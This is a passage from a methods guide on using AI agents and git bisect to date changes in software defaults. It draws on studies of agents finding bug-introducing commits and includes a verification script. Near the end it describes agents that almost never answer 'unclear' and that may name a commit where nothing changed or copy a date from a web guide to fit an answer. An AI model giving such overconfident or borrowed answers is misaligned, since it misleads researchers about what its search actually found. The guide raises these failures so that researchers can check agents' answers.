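Open agents can help estimate how many changes documentation misses. In the invented searches above, the documentation included 10 of the 20 changes found in the code, or half. If a closed agent's documentation shows 6 changes, a first guess at the true number is 12. This assumes both vendors document their changes equally well, which is hard to check. Anthropic's tables of defaults, for instance, missed a 17-day change to headless runs.

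### Using AI agents to search a history

AI agents can do much of the searching, and several recent studies have tested them on a similar task, finding the commit that introduced a bug. *SWE-Time* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to dating a default because its agents start from a description of changed behaviour. It gave each agent a report that something had stopped working, along with the project's history, and counted an answer as right only if it named the exact commit. It included 631 such cases from 49 projects.

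The best agent running in Claude Code, which used the model Claude Opus 4.8, was right in 61.2 per cent of cases. It scored 77.7 per cent on direct searches within one part of the program, but 45.5 per cent on searches that took several steps and crossed between parts. Many changes to defaults require the harder kind of search, because a computed default can depend on rules in several files.

Xiao and colleagues also ran the test on 300 of the cases with the code hidden, leaving only the list of commits with their messages and other details. The score fell from 62 to 28 per cent. An agent looking for permission changes in a list of commit titles would probably have missed Codex's commit *Onboarding flow with persistence* too.

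Agents do better when they start from the commit that fixed a bug. Risse and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, gave an agent the fix and the history of every file it touched. The agent picked out short strings, typically about 21 characters long, and searched the older commits for them, much as a person would with `git log -S`. It was right for 87 of 100 recent Linux fixes. Its 13 failures are instructive for anyone tracing a default:

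- In 4, the right commit was in the history of a file that the agent hadn't been given.
- In 3, the agent chose a commit that had modified the relevant code instead of the one that introduced the flaw.
- In 2, it chose a commit within three places of the right one.
- In 3, the supposedly correct answer was itself doubtful.
- In 1, the researchers couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

The results depend heavily on how the researcher sets up the search. In *AgentSZZ*, Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave a small model five restricted git tools and instructions for tracing bugs, and it found 71 per cent of the right commits in the Linux kernel. A general-purpose agent with the same model and an ordinary command line found at most 16 per cent in any set of projects, because it kept exploring without settling on an answer. Risse and Böhme got good results from general-purpose agents, but they used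 mostly stronger models and had already collected the candidate commits into files.

The agent's answer is a lead to check, and most of the checking needs no AI. Lyu and colleagues looked up every commit identifier in the repository and discarded any that didn't exist. An existing commit can still be the wrong one, so the next step is to test the program immediately before and after it. Xiao and colleagues verified their answer key in this way. For the Codex change to `/tmp`, the `probe.sh` script used earlier with `git bisect` can do the test:

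```
C=COMMIT-FROM-AGENT
git rev-parse --verify --quiet "$C^{commit}" || echo 'no such commit'
git merge-base --is-ancestor "$C" origin/main || echo 'not on the main branch'
for c in "$C^" "$C"; do
  git switch -q --detach "$c" || break
  ../probe.sh; echo "$c: $?"
done
```

If the agent is right, the last two lines end in 0 and 1. Two equal numbers mean the behaviour didn't change at that commit, and 125 means the test couldn't run. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) describes a system in which, after such tests, a language model reads the code changes and the test output to judge whether a failure comes from the proposed commit or from something unrelated, such as a broken test environment.

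Asking the agent how sure it is gives less protection. *Time Travel* (2025), which combines a language model with `git bisect`, includes a confidence score from 0 to 100 in the answer for each commit. But when Härtel let three agents answer "unclear", they almost never did, and each used that answer at most once among about 86 cases that people had labelled unclear. Those agents ran on older models, so it's worth testing a current model, for example by giving it a stretch of history in which the default is known not to have changed and seeing whether it names a commit anyway.

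An agent may also answer from memory or from the web. When Härtel gave a model only the names of repositories, it still classified 82 per cent of them correctly as serious software projects or not. An agent with web access could find a third-party guide, copy its date and look for a commit that fits. Xiao and colleagues, Risse and Böhme, and Härtel all cut off their agents' internet access. A researcher can do the same for the repository search and require the agent to return the commands it ran and the lines of code it relied on, for the record's evidence field.
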